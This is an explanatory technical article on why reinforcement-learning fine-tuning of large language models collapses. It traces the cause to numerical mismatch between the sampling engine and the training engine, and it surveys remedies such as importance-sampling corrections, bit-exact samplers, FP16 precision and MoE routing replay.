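# Designing stable reinforcement learning algorithms for large language models: what the causes of training collapse imply

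## What is reinforcement learning fine-tuning, and what does a collapse look like?

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training, after the model has learned to predict text. The model writes answers to prompts, a checker scores the answers, and an optimisation algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers use the method mostly where a program can check the result, as in competition mathematics and coding. The reasoning models that appeared from 2024 onwards got much of their ability from it.

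Training can also *collapse*, meaning that reward and test accuracy fall sharply and stay low. A run may improve for hundreds of steps and then lose most of its gains, sometimes within a few dozen steps and sometimes over several hundred. Engineers used to look for the cause in the learning rate, the reward or the algorithm. In 2025 several groups found another possible cause. The software that generates the answers and the software that computes the updates assign slightly different probabilities to the same words, even when both use the same weights.

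### One training step

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Reinforcement learning researchers call this mapping from text to probabilities a *policy*. Two programs run the policy during training. The *sampler*, a fast inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, generates the answers. The *trainer*, usually FSDP or Megatron, recomputes the probabilities of the generated tokens, uses them to compute gradients and updates the weights.

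*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, gives figures for one training step. The sampler generates 16 answers to each of 512 prompts. A checker compares every final answer with the reference solution and awards 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. The system turns these rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better an answer scored than the other answers to the same prompt. The trainer then splits the 8,192 answers into 16 portions and updates the weights once per portion. The system copies the new weights into the sampler before the next step begins.

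The advantage comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average of the group as the baseline. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$,

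$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all 16 are right, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, so DAPO discards such prompts.

### The policy gradient and clipping

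Let $\pi_\theta$ be the policy that the trainer computes from weights $\theta$, $x$ a prompt, $y$ an answer and $R(x,y)$ its reward. The aim is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, and the policy gradient gives the direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

A token's *score* is the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in weight space that makes the token more probable. An update adds up the scores of the sampled tokens, each multiplied by the reward of the answer that contains the token. The algorithm that does only this is called REINFORCE.

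Averaged over the policy's own choices, the score is zero. Since $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, the sum over all possible next tokens $a$ is

$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)=\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Probabilities always sum to one, so the policy cannot make every response more probable at once. For the same reason, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over responses sampled from the policy. An algorithm can therefore subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce noise without changing the expected update, because the baseline only multiplies this gradient.

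The cancellation holds only if the tokens are drawn from $\pi_\theta$, the distribution whose scores the trainer computes. In practice they come from the sampler's distribution, $\mu_\theta$, and the sum becomes $\sum_a(\mu_\theta(a)-\pi_\theta(a))\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)$, which is generally not zero. For example, suppose there are only two tokens, and the trainer gives each a probability of 0.5 while the sampler gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If every answer earns a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn. Yet under plain REINFORCE without a baseline, the expected gradient for the first token's logit (the raw number that the model converts into a probability) is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. This equals the difference between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities for that token, and the update pulls the trainer towards the sampler.

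GRPO adds a safeguard for a different difficulty. By the time the trainer reaches the sixteenth portion of answers, its weights are no longer the weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$ that generated them. GRPO therefore takes over PPO's clipped objective:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]$$

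Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under $\theta_{\text{old}}$, and $|y_i|$ is the answer's length. The original version also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model. DAPO omits this penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point.

Because of the minimum, a token in a good answer stops contributing gradient once its probability rises above $1+\varepsilon$ times its old value, and a token in a bad answer stops once its probability falls below $1-\varepsilon$ times its old value. Tokens whose probabilities have moved the wrong way keep their gradient, so the trainer can still correct them. The upper limit restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. In DAPO's example with $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token at probability 0.01 may rise only to 0.012, while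 a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. DAPO therefore uses 0.2 for the lower limit and 0.28 for the upper one.

### Two ratios for one token

Clipping does nothing about a disagreement between sampler and trainer. Both probabilities in $\rho$ normally come from the trainer, so just before the first update $\rho$ equals 1 for every token, whatever probability the sampler had used. To keep the two matters apart, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, define two quantities:

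$$\underbrace{k_t=\frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{mismatch ratio}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\rho_t=\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{update ratio}}$$

Suppose the sampler assigned probability 0.50 to a token and then drew it. The trainer, with the same weights, gives that token probability 0.40, and after a few updates it gives 0.44. The mismatch ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, and the update ratio is 0.44/0.40 = 1.1. Their product is 0.44/0.50 = 0.88, which is the current trainer's probability divided by the probability with which the sampler drew the token.

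That product is the weight that *importance sampling* requires. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another, by multiplying each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities. For any quantity $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}f(a)\right]=\sum_a\mu(a)\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}f(a)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[f(a)],$$

provided that $\mu$ gives some probability to everything $\pi$ can produce. Tokens that the sampler draws too often count for less, and tokens that it draws too rarely count for more. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a study by Alibaba's Qwen team, split the exact token weight into the same two factors. Ordinary GRPO uses only the second, 1.1 in the example. Li (2025), in *Rollout Correction*, part of the manual for the training library verl, calls this a common implementation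 mistake: the code treats the trainer's old policy as if it had written the answers.

Multiplying by 0.88 corrects only part of the mismatch. As Yu and colleagues point out, a token's weight corrects the choice of that token given the text before it, but the sampler's differences have already affected that text. A full correction multiplies together the weights of all tokens in the answer, so a ratio of 1.001 per token compounds to 2.7 over a thousand tokens. Large weights make the updates noisy, so practical methods cap them (truncated importance sampling, TIS) or drop the tokens or answers with large weights (masked importance sampling, MIS).

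The two factors also have different origins. The update ratio measures *staleness*, which arises when older weights generated the answers used for training. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to making several updates on one batch of answers and to asynchronous systems, in which a single answer may contain text from successive versions of the model. A designer can reduce staleness by making fewer or smaller updates per batch, but this slows training. The mismatch ratio measures the numerical *training-inference mismatch*, which is present even when each batch is used for only one update. Algorithms intended to be *on-policy*, meaning that they learn only from the current policy's own answers, are therefore slightly off-policy. Li and Liu (2025) distinguish two harms that can follow: bias, which steers the update in a wrong direction, and variance, which can stall progress.

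### Why two engines disagree about the same weights

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. He also added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in random orders and got 102 different totals. Much of today's training uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer than three significant decimal digits. More digits help, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that they offer no theoretical guarantee of identical results.

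According to Thinking Machines, the order of additions changes during text generation because batch sizes vary, and routines ("kernels") on a graphics processor (GPU) divide long sums differently for small and large batches. A popular explanation instead blames the unpredictable sequence in which the GPU's many parallel cores finish, but the same batch of requests gives the same result every time, bit for bit. Thinking Machines requested 1,000 completions of one prompt from the model Qwen3-235B, with the engine always taking the most probable token, and received 80 different texts. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

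That variation arose inside one engine. The sampler and trainer also use different kernels and often different model code. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two engines, both running the weights of Qwen3-8B, on a sentence the sampler generated, "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The engines agreed closely on most of these tokens. But where the sampler wrote "that", the trainer gave the highest probability, about 0.56, to a colon followed by a line break.

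Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models enlarge such differences. In each layer, a router scores many sub-networks, called experts, and sends the token through the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a rounding error can decide which one runs, and the layer's output may then change a lot. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured this on about 20 million tokens of answers by the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B to 2,048 mathematics problems. Roughly 10% of routing decisions differed between the engines, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. They also compared the MoE model with Qwen3-8B, a dense model, which runs all its weights for every token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the engines, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions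 are, was 0.0015 for the MoE model and 0.00064 for the dense one. Tokens on which the engines' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the MoE model as in the dense one.

Comparing two models of different sizes is imperfect, but Ma and colleagues also made the trainer use the experts that the sampler had chosen. This reduced the divergence to 0.00075, almost the dense model's level, which is good evidence that routing accounts for most of the excess. Yu and colleagues reach a compatible result with a different method. In an MoE model, they find that rounding explains the many small discrepancies, while disagreement over experts greatly amplifies the rare large ones.

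### How researchers connected the mismatch with collapse

In a post published on 5 August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote the REINFORCE update with two policies instead of one, using vLLM's policy to generate the samples and FSDP's to compute the gradient. They reported that vLLM gave some tokens a probability of 1 while FSDP gave the same tokens a probability of 0. They proposed correcting the mismatch with truncated importance sampling, and showed a run on a dense 32-billion-parameter model that performed better with it. Their later conference paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, also argues that using the same weights in two engines turns on-policy learning into off-policy learning.

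Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) described four GRPO experiments at ByteDance in a post of 17 September. The experiments trained Qwen3-14B-Base to reason with tools, using 1,024 answers per step. All four runs learned steadily for a while, then their gradient norms exploded and the model collapsed. The standard fixes did not help. Some of the runs made only one update per batch, so staleness could not be the cause, and the group began to suspect the engines. By itself, this process of elimination shows only that something below the algorithm was wrong. Thinking Machines had published a more direct observation a week earlier. In its uncorrected run, the loss and the KL divergence between sampler and trainer both spiked around step 318, and the reward crashed at about the same time. A run with importance weights continued smoothly.

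### The signs of a collapse

Zheng and colleagues call training stable when reward and benchmark scores rise steadily and the model's internal state changes smoothly. Collapses take different forms. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* describes an MoE run in which REINFORCE improved the model until about step 280. Training reward then dropped from 0.574 to 0.255 and the validation score from 0.293 to 0.067, with clear disturbances in the gradient. In a GRPO run on the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then fell almost to zero between steps 1,610 and 1,665. In a third run, where the trainer used the sampler's recorded probabilities as the denominator of the update ratio, reward fell to about 0.4 without a comparable spike in the loss.

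Practitioners watch several signals at once because each has gaps.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Whether the model still improves on its training prompts | Whether the skill transfers; *DAPO* often found little correlation with validation accuracy |
| Test accuracy | Loss of ability on unseen problems | The cause, and the exact onset, since teams usually test only every few dozen steps |
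| Entropy (how evenly the policy spreads its probability) | Too low: the model has stopped exploring. Too high: gibberish and repetition | Whether the engines, the reward or the algorithm moved it |
| Gradient norm (the size of the gradient) | Sudden explosions, as Liu and colleagues saw | Slow decline; in the small GRPO run reward fell well before the norm rose |
| Answer length | Runaway or shrinking answers | Whether a change is harmful; length can stagnate or dip in healthy runs |
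| Mean mismatch | The general level of disagreement | Rare, extreme tokens |
| Maximum mismatch | The worst single token | How many others resemble it; larger batches also raise the maximum by chance |
| Spread of the mismatch | How unequal the importance weights would be | Whether that inequality is harming the run |

Some obvious statistics hide the mismatch. Swift's *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, a page in the manual of another training framework, lists the mean importance weight among the metrics to log and gives its ideal value as 1. But this average mismatch ratio, taken over the sampler's own tokens, has an expected value of 1 however much the engines disagree, as the importance sampling identity shows when $f=1$. A mean far from 1 therefore points to a bug or to rare tokens with enormous weights, while a mean near 1 is only weak evidence that the engines agree. The manual's other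 measures, such as the effective sample size (how many equally weighted samples the weighted batch is worth), are more informative.

A similar problem affects the *log-probability gap*, the trainer's log-probability of a token minus the sampler's, which is −0.22 for the token with probabilities 0.40 and 0.50. Positive and negative gaps largely cancel in an average, so it is safer to average their absolute values, but this mean can still be small when a few gaps are large. In the Qwen3-1.7B experiment, it stayed small while the largest absolute gap in a batch approached 1.0, a factor of 2.7 in probability. Part of the reason is that the model is confident about most tokens, and Yu and colleagues show that the same disagreement in odds changes the mismatch ratio far less when the model is confident. For example, if the trainer's odds are twice the sampler's, the ratio is 1.9 when the trainer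 gives the token a probability of 0.1, but only 1.01 when it gives 0.99.

What a KL curve shows also depends on which two policies it compares. Many training systems plot the divergence between the current and old policies, both computed by the trainer. In the small GRPO run, that curve stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling, because it tracks the update ratio and contains no term for the sampler. The divergence between sampler and trainer does respond to the mismatch between them, but in Thinking Machines' run it jumped at about the same time as the crash, too late to give a warning and too close to show which came first. Its trend may be more useful than its level. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that the size of the mismatch depends on how training has changed the weights and that smaller updates suppress it, which would be unexpected if the mismatch were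 only a fixed background of rounding noise.

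## Does removing the mismatch between sampler and trainer prevent collapse?

A mismatch that rises while the reward falls could be a cause of the collapse or a by-product of it. Several groups published tests of this in 2025 and 2026. They trained the same model twice with the same recipe, once with an ordinary sampler and once with a sampler that gives every token exactly the trainer's probability. In every comparison where the ordinary run collapsed, the exact run did not. Where the ordinary run stayed stable, exact agreement raised the reward somewhat at most, and sometimes had no measurable benefit.

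### The VeXact experiments

Researchers at ByteDance built an exact sampler, VeXact, for *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, the paper that reported several of the collapses described above. VeXact and the trainer share the kernels for the forward pass, which turns text into probabilities. These kernels are *batch-invariant*, meaning they add up the numbers for one token in the same order whatever other requests are in the batch. VeXact also avoids splitting a layer's sums across GPUs, which would change the order again. Because both programs do the same additions in the same order, their probabilities agree to the last bit.

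The largest experiment used 64 GPUs to train the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics, with answers of up to 20,480 tokens. It used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so neither staleness nor clipping could affect the comparison. The vLLM run, which is the MoE run described above, collapsed after step 280. With VeXact, training reward reached 0.753 and the validation score reached 0.534, compared with 0.574 and 0.293 in the vLLM run just before its collapse.

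The group also trained the dense model Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, on 64 prompts per batch in four portions of 16. The ordinary run, which is the small GRPO run described above, ended with a reward of almost zero, while the exact run stayed stable. Exact runs with two other random seeds, with another set of problems and with Llama-3.2-1B were also stable. The later portions of each batch were slightly stale in both the ordinary and exact runs, so this amount of staleness was not enough to cause a collapse without the mismatch.

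### Why neither choice of old probability repairs GRPO

GRPO divides a token's current probability by its old one. Most systems recompute the old probability in the trainer, but some save a forward pass by using the probability that the sampler recorded. The ByteDance group found that training can collapse either way.

Recomputation leaves the mismatch ratio out of the loss, and the group found that the resulting error depends on the sign of the advantage. Suppose the missing factor averages 1.02 over the tokens of good answers and 0.98 over those of bad ones. The update then gives good answers about 2% too little weight and bad answers about 2% too much. Yet the average factor over all tokens is 1.00, and a typical estimate of the KL divergence would be only about 0.0002. Such estimates measure how far apart the two engines are without using the advantages, so they can't reveal an error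 whose direction differs between good and bad answers.

Using the sampler's recorded probability restores the missing factor, but clipping then measures change from the sampler's probability instead of the trainer's. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.40 and the trainer gave it 0.50, the ratio is already 1.25 before the first update. If the answer was good and the upper limit is 1.2, clipping discards the token's gradient. If the trainer then lowers the probability to 0.45, the ratio is 1.125, which looks like an increase. In the ByteDance experiments, 17.3% of early token updates moved in the wrong direction under this scheme.

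### How close corrections come to the exact run

An exact run also provides a standard for judging corrections that take less compute. The ByteDance group compared four of them. Two only reject whole answers. They sum a measure of disagreement over an answer's tokens and drop the answer if the total exceeds a threshold. One measures disagreement by the mismatch ratio. The other uses the current trainer's probability divided by the sampler's, which also includes the policy's change since the answers were generated. Rejection by the mismatch ratio produced higher rewards. The group's explanation is that this ratio measures whether the trainer started close enough to the sampler, whereas the other ratio largely duplicates clipping.

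The remaining two variants also multiply each token's loss by its mismatch ratio, capped at 2, before rejecting answers. They followed the exact run most closely, and the choice between two common formulas for measuring the disagreement made little difference. The group concludes that both the token level and the answer level matter, because an answer with a moderate total can contain a few extreme tokens, and many small discrepancies can add up to a large one. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects, because the variants with the cap also use the trainer's probability instead of the sampler's as the old value inside the clipped loss. Part of the improvement may come from that change.

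Good corrections can thus work almost as well as exact agreement between sampler and trainer, at least in this setting. They still discard some useful answers, and their thresholds need tuning. A rising reward shows that a threshold is tolerable, but not how close the run is to one without mismatch. The group therefore recommends calibrating corrections against a run in which sampler and trainer agree exactly.

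### Repetitions with other exact systems

Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) repeated the large experiment in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, using Unimatch, an independent exact system. They followed the VeXact recipe for the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B but let the sampler and trainer split the model across GPUs in different ways, as production systems do. Over 300 steps and 16.6 billion tokens, the sampler and trainer gave identical probabilities for every token, whereas in the ordinary run they disagreed on 88% of tokens.

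For the first 120 steps, the pass rates of the ordinary and exact runs differed by at most 1.1 percentage points. Between steps 121 and 220 the ordinary run trailed by 0.7 to 1.8 points, and then it collapsed. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition exam, fell from 34.3% to 2.2%, while the exact run finished at 36.7%. The mismatch, measured on tokens of equal entropy, rose 12 to 28 steps before the gradient norm and the score changed. This order is more consistent with the mismatch causing the collapse than the simultaneous spikes in Thinking Machines' run are.

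Zhu and colleagues also tried truncated importance sampling, which delayed the collapse by only 20 steps. A run that combined four corrections, starting from the ordinary run's checkpoint at step 200, avoided the collapse and reached 35.8%, although a considerable part of the mismatch remained. A run can therefore avoid collapse despite some mismatch, at least for another 100 steps.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with GRPO on a small dense model, using the test problems from *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The ordinary run's reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. The exact run remained stable through step 600.

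Two shorter comparisons ended before any collapse. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, a post from November 2025, the run of Qwen3-1.7B without the mismatch earned a higher reward over 100 steps of school mathematics. Jiang (2026), in *IsoExec*, trained the MoE model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 50 steps and saw no meaningful improvement in reward, as Zhu and colleagues' early steps would suggest. But runs can collapse sooner. Jiang also describes a case from the company Fireworks, where a run of the model GLM-5.2 collapsed around step 20. Clipping had discarded roughly 45% of that run's tokens, while a run with bit-identical engines clipped none and stayed stable.

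| Exact system | Model and algorithm | Ordinary run | Exact run | Time relative to the ordinary system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeXact | Qwen3-30B-A3B, REINFORCE | Validation score falls from 0.293 to 0.067 | Reaches 0.534 | 7.3–10.9× per step, as measured by Zhu and colleagues |
| Unimatch (Zhu and colleagues) | Qwen3-30B-A3B, REINFORCE++ | AIME 2024 falls from 34.3% to 2.2% | 36.7% at step 300 | 0.98–1.04× per step |
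| Detent (Xin and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO | Reward falls from 0.733 to 0.436 | Reward reaches 0.843 | 1.18× per token |
| TorchTitan with vLLM | Qwen3-1.7B, 100 steps | No collapse | Higher reward | 2.4× |
| IsoExec (Jiang) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, DAPO, 50 steps | No collapse | No meaningful gain | 1.25× per step |

Zhu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and all the runs in the table concern mathematics. The exact systems also change the arithmetic. For example, Unimatch's forward pass has a smaller average error than the ordinary engines', which might have helped prevent collapse. But VeXact and Detent prevented collapses without Unimatch's special arithmetic, so agreement between sampler and trainer is the more plausible explanation. The results show that the mismatch was necessary for the collapses in these settings, but not that an exact run can never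 collapse.

### What exact agreement costs

Fast engines get much of their speed from splitting long sums and computing the parts in parallel, but different splits produce different rounding errors. The simplest remedy is to make both engines add in the same order and give up any splits that change that order. VeXact does this, which is the main reason it is so slow.

Removing most of the differences between the sampler's and trainer's computations barely reduces the mismatch. Zhu and colleagues found that changing a single setting of the ordinary engines, such as the batch size or the number of GPUs that share a layer, produced 95–99% of the usual mismatch. They then took two exactly matching computations and, in one of them, altered one number in the first layer, for one token, by the smallest possible amount. On the tokens that followed, the two computations differed by 69–91% of the usual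 amount. A deep network amplifies one tiny difference until its effect is about as large as that of many differences together. The average mismatch therefore depends much more on how coarsely the engines round and how strongly the model amplifies errors than on how many sources of error remain.

Exact agreement therefore requires batch-invariant kernels, but they are not sufficient. When Zhu and colleagues used such kernels in an experiment, changing only the number of GPUs that share each layer from four to two still produced 98.3% of the usual difference.

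Batch invariance by itself used to slow inference considerably. The inference engines SGLang and vLLM offer deterministic modes that keep one conservative kernel for each operation. According to Xin and colleagues, these modes multiply the time per output token by 1.67 to 10.3. Their program, Detent, lowers this factor to between 1.04 and 1.17. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the batch affects the result only because the engine uses the batch size to choose among kernels. Detent traces how the engine makes this choice and finds the few values that must stay fixed. For one attention kernel on Llama-3.1-70B, the choice involves 8,076 intermediate values, and Detent fixes three of them. A tuning run of 10 to 20 minutes then selects good settings for the expected workload. If the traffic changes, badly matched settings can be up to four times as slow.

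Detent guarantees that the trainer and sampler agree only if both divide the model across GPUs in the same way. They usually need different divisions, because a trainer must store gradients and optimiser data, while a sampler must hold many unfinished answers in memory. IsoExec allows different divisions by making both engines follow the same fixed tree of additions. This made generation 31% slower and training 19% slower in Jiang's experiment.

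Unimatch makes results independent of the order in which numbers are added. Where possible, it splits the work so that each GPU computes complete results, which then only need to be placed side by side. Elsewhere it converts the numbers to integers on a common scale before adding them. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 or 101 depending on the order, but in units of 0.1 it becomes 1000 + 4 + 4 = 1008 in any order. The scale is hard to choose because it must be set before all the numbers are known. For attention, Unimatch bases it on the part of the text nearest the current token, which both engines always have.

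With these methods, a training step takes about as long as usual, but they require more engineering and memory. Unimatch comprises about 43,000 lines of code and raises the trainer's peak memory by 21–34%. Unimatch works only on GPUs that return the same bits for each instruction, and a new type of layer may need new kernels in both engines. The first exact system described in the vLLM post had a related maintenance problem, because it contained two copies of the model code and any small change to one would have broken the agreement between sampler and trainer.

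DeepSeek adopted batch-invariant kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes bitwise alignment of pre-training, post-training and inference as a design goal, for the sake of debugging, stability analysis and consistent behaviour after training. DeepSeek's engineers wrote two attention kernels for generation. One processes a whole sequence on a single part of the GPU, which is efficient while there are enough sequences to occupy all parts. The other is used when there are too few, and spreads a sequence over several parts but adds the numbers in the same order as the first. For matrix multiplication, the engineers mostly abandoned the usual technique of splitting long sums and recovered the lost speed through other optimisations. The report describes the remaining overhead as minimal. However, Zhu and colleagues write that most production systems still accept the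 mismatch and rely on corrections in the algorithm, because earlier exact systems were too slow.

### Finer rounding with FP16

If amplified rounding errors determine the size of the mismatch, smaller rounding errors should shrink it everywhere. Qi and colleagues therefore replaced bfloat16 (BF16) with the older format FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but BF16 uses 8 for the exponent and 7 for the digits, while FP16 uses 5 and 10. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16, so rounding errors are eight times smaller in FP16.

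In exchange, FP16 covers a much narrower range. Its largest number is about 65,500, and very small gradients round to zero. Training software handles small gradients with *loss scaling*, which multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor before updating the weights. If a gradient overflows, the software reduces the factor. Mainstream frameworks already include this procedure, so switching to FP16 takes a few lines of code and doesn't slow training.

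Qi and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter model answer competition problems and compared the probabilities that the two engines gave to whole answers. The mismatch was about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16. FP16's finer precision did not make the answers themselves better. On AIME 2024, the model scored 29.9% with BF16, 30.9% with FP16 and 28.4% with the 32-bit format FP32.

The training set contained 1,460 problems that the same model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should eventually learn nearly all of them, so failure to do so suggests a flaw in the algorithm. With BF16 and the training library verl, GRPO peaked at 73% training accuracy and then collapsed. Truncated importance sampling on single tokens raised the peak to 82% but did not prevent the collapse. Masking whole answers by their mismatch ratio prevented collapse, but learning was slow and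 accuracy stopped at 95%. With FP16, a plain importance-weighted policy gradient reached 99%, and the other algorithms performed almost equally well.

The result also held for larger models and other methods. With three algorithms, Qwen3-30B-A3B trained more stably and reached higher rewards in FP16 than in BF16. The dense Qwen3-14B also improved faster in FP16. OctoThinker-3B, a model from the Llama family, became unstable after about 150 steps in BF16 but trained smoothly in FP16.

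These comparisons change the precision of the gradients as well as the mismatch, so they don't show which of the two matters. Qi and colleagues separated them better in another experiment, where they kept the trainer in BF16 and raised only the sampler's precision. Training lasted longer as the sampler became more precise, and with an FP32 sampler it showed no sign of collapse. The trainer's rounding was as coarse as before, so more precise gradients can't explain the improvement. However, the FP32 sampler made generation nearly three times slower, so this combination is impractical.

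Qi and colleagues call floating-point precision the root cause of the mismatch. Xin and colleagues' exact run on the same problems used BF16 in both engines and remained stable, so coarse rounding did no serious harm when both engines rounded in the same way. This suggests a narrower conclusion, that FP16 works because it makes the engines disagree less.

FP16 leaves a small mismatch, and Qi and colleagues still saw occasional spikes in verl. They also expect that very large models may exceed the format's range. Like exact agreement, FP16 improves the sampler's version of the policy, which is the one that gets deployed, whereas importance weights optimise the trainer's version. Qi and colleagues suspect that this difference is partly why the best BF16 method scored 34% on AIME 2024, against 39% with FP16. That method's noisy importance weights may also explain some of the gap.

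### Matching formats in 8 bits

Many developers want to reduce precision further, because 8-bit numbers (FP8) make generation faster and save memory. Eight bits cover only a small range, so the software stores numbers in groups that share a scale. A group may be a whole matrix, a row or a small block, and two engines that group the same weights differently will round them differently.

*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a large MoE model, compares two such configurations. In the first, the sampler used blockwise FP8 and the trainer used MXFP8, an 8-bit format with a different scaling scheme, and the reward collapsed. In the second, both engines used blockwise FP8 and training was stable until it converged, so agreement between the formats mattered more than the number of bits. Engines that use the same format can still differ, because their kernels can add numbers in different orders. Xin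 and colleagues also note that if the engine computes one scale for a whole matrix of intermediate results, that scale depends on every request in the batch. Exact agreement would then require separate scales for each token or scales fixed in advance.

Matching the formats can also make the trainer worse. In *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), moving the trainer to FP8 as well as the sampler lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's average benchmark score by 11.5 points with one scale per matrix, 10.6 with one per row and 3.5 with one per block. A designer who wants 8-bit generation has to choose between a mismatch and less accurate training, though using small blocks reduces the loss of accuracy.

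The model's architecture and the software limit the choice further. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports that 8-bit samplers worked well with BF16 trainers on dense models. With an MoE model, four attempts to run an 8-bit sampler on the same GPUs as the trainer failed before training began, because the permitted block sizes did not fit the dimensions of the experts or the available memory. These were software failures rather than training collapses, and the collection recommends a BF16 sampler as the solution.

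### Replaying the sampler's expert choices

In MoE models, much of the amplification happens in the router, where a rounding error can send a token to a different expert. Ma and colleagues' method, Rollout Routing Replay (R3), interrupts it there. While generating an answer, the sampler records which experts each layer chose for each token. The trainer then uses these experts instead of choosing its own. It still computes how much weight each expert receives:

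$$g_i=\frac{I_i\,e^{s_i}}{\sum_j I_j\,e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the trainer's router score for expert $i$, and $I_i$ is 1 if the sampler chose that expert and 0 otherwise. Because the trainer computes the scores, gradients still reach the router, so it can keep learning.

Ma and colleagues found that replay halved the KL divergence between the engines, bringing it close to the level of a dense model, and made tokens with large discrepancies about ten times rarer. They then trained two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B for up to 180 steps. The table gives the best average score on four mathematics benchmarks and the step at which each run collapsed.

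| Starting model and updates per batch | GRPO | GRPO with TIS | GRPO with R3 | GRPO with TIS and R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, one | 62.2, collapse at step 60 | 66.2, collapse at step 105 | 71.8, no collapse | 70.1, no collapse |
| Base, one | 61.7, collapse at step 105 | 69.2, no collapse | 70.7, no collapse | 69.2, no collapse |
| Instruction-tuned, eight | 48.8, collapse at step 120 | – | 68.1, no collapse | – |

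In the fastest collapse, more than 10% of tokens eventually had probabilities that differed by a factor of two or more between the engines. In the runs with replay, the share stayed below 0.01%. Adding truncated importance sampling to replay did not help and may have hurt slightly, presumably because little mismatch remained to correct. Replay also helped with a second MoE model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and on a software-engineering task, where ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 90 steps with a score of 31.8% and the run with replay reached 38.6%.

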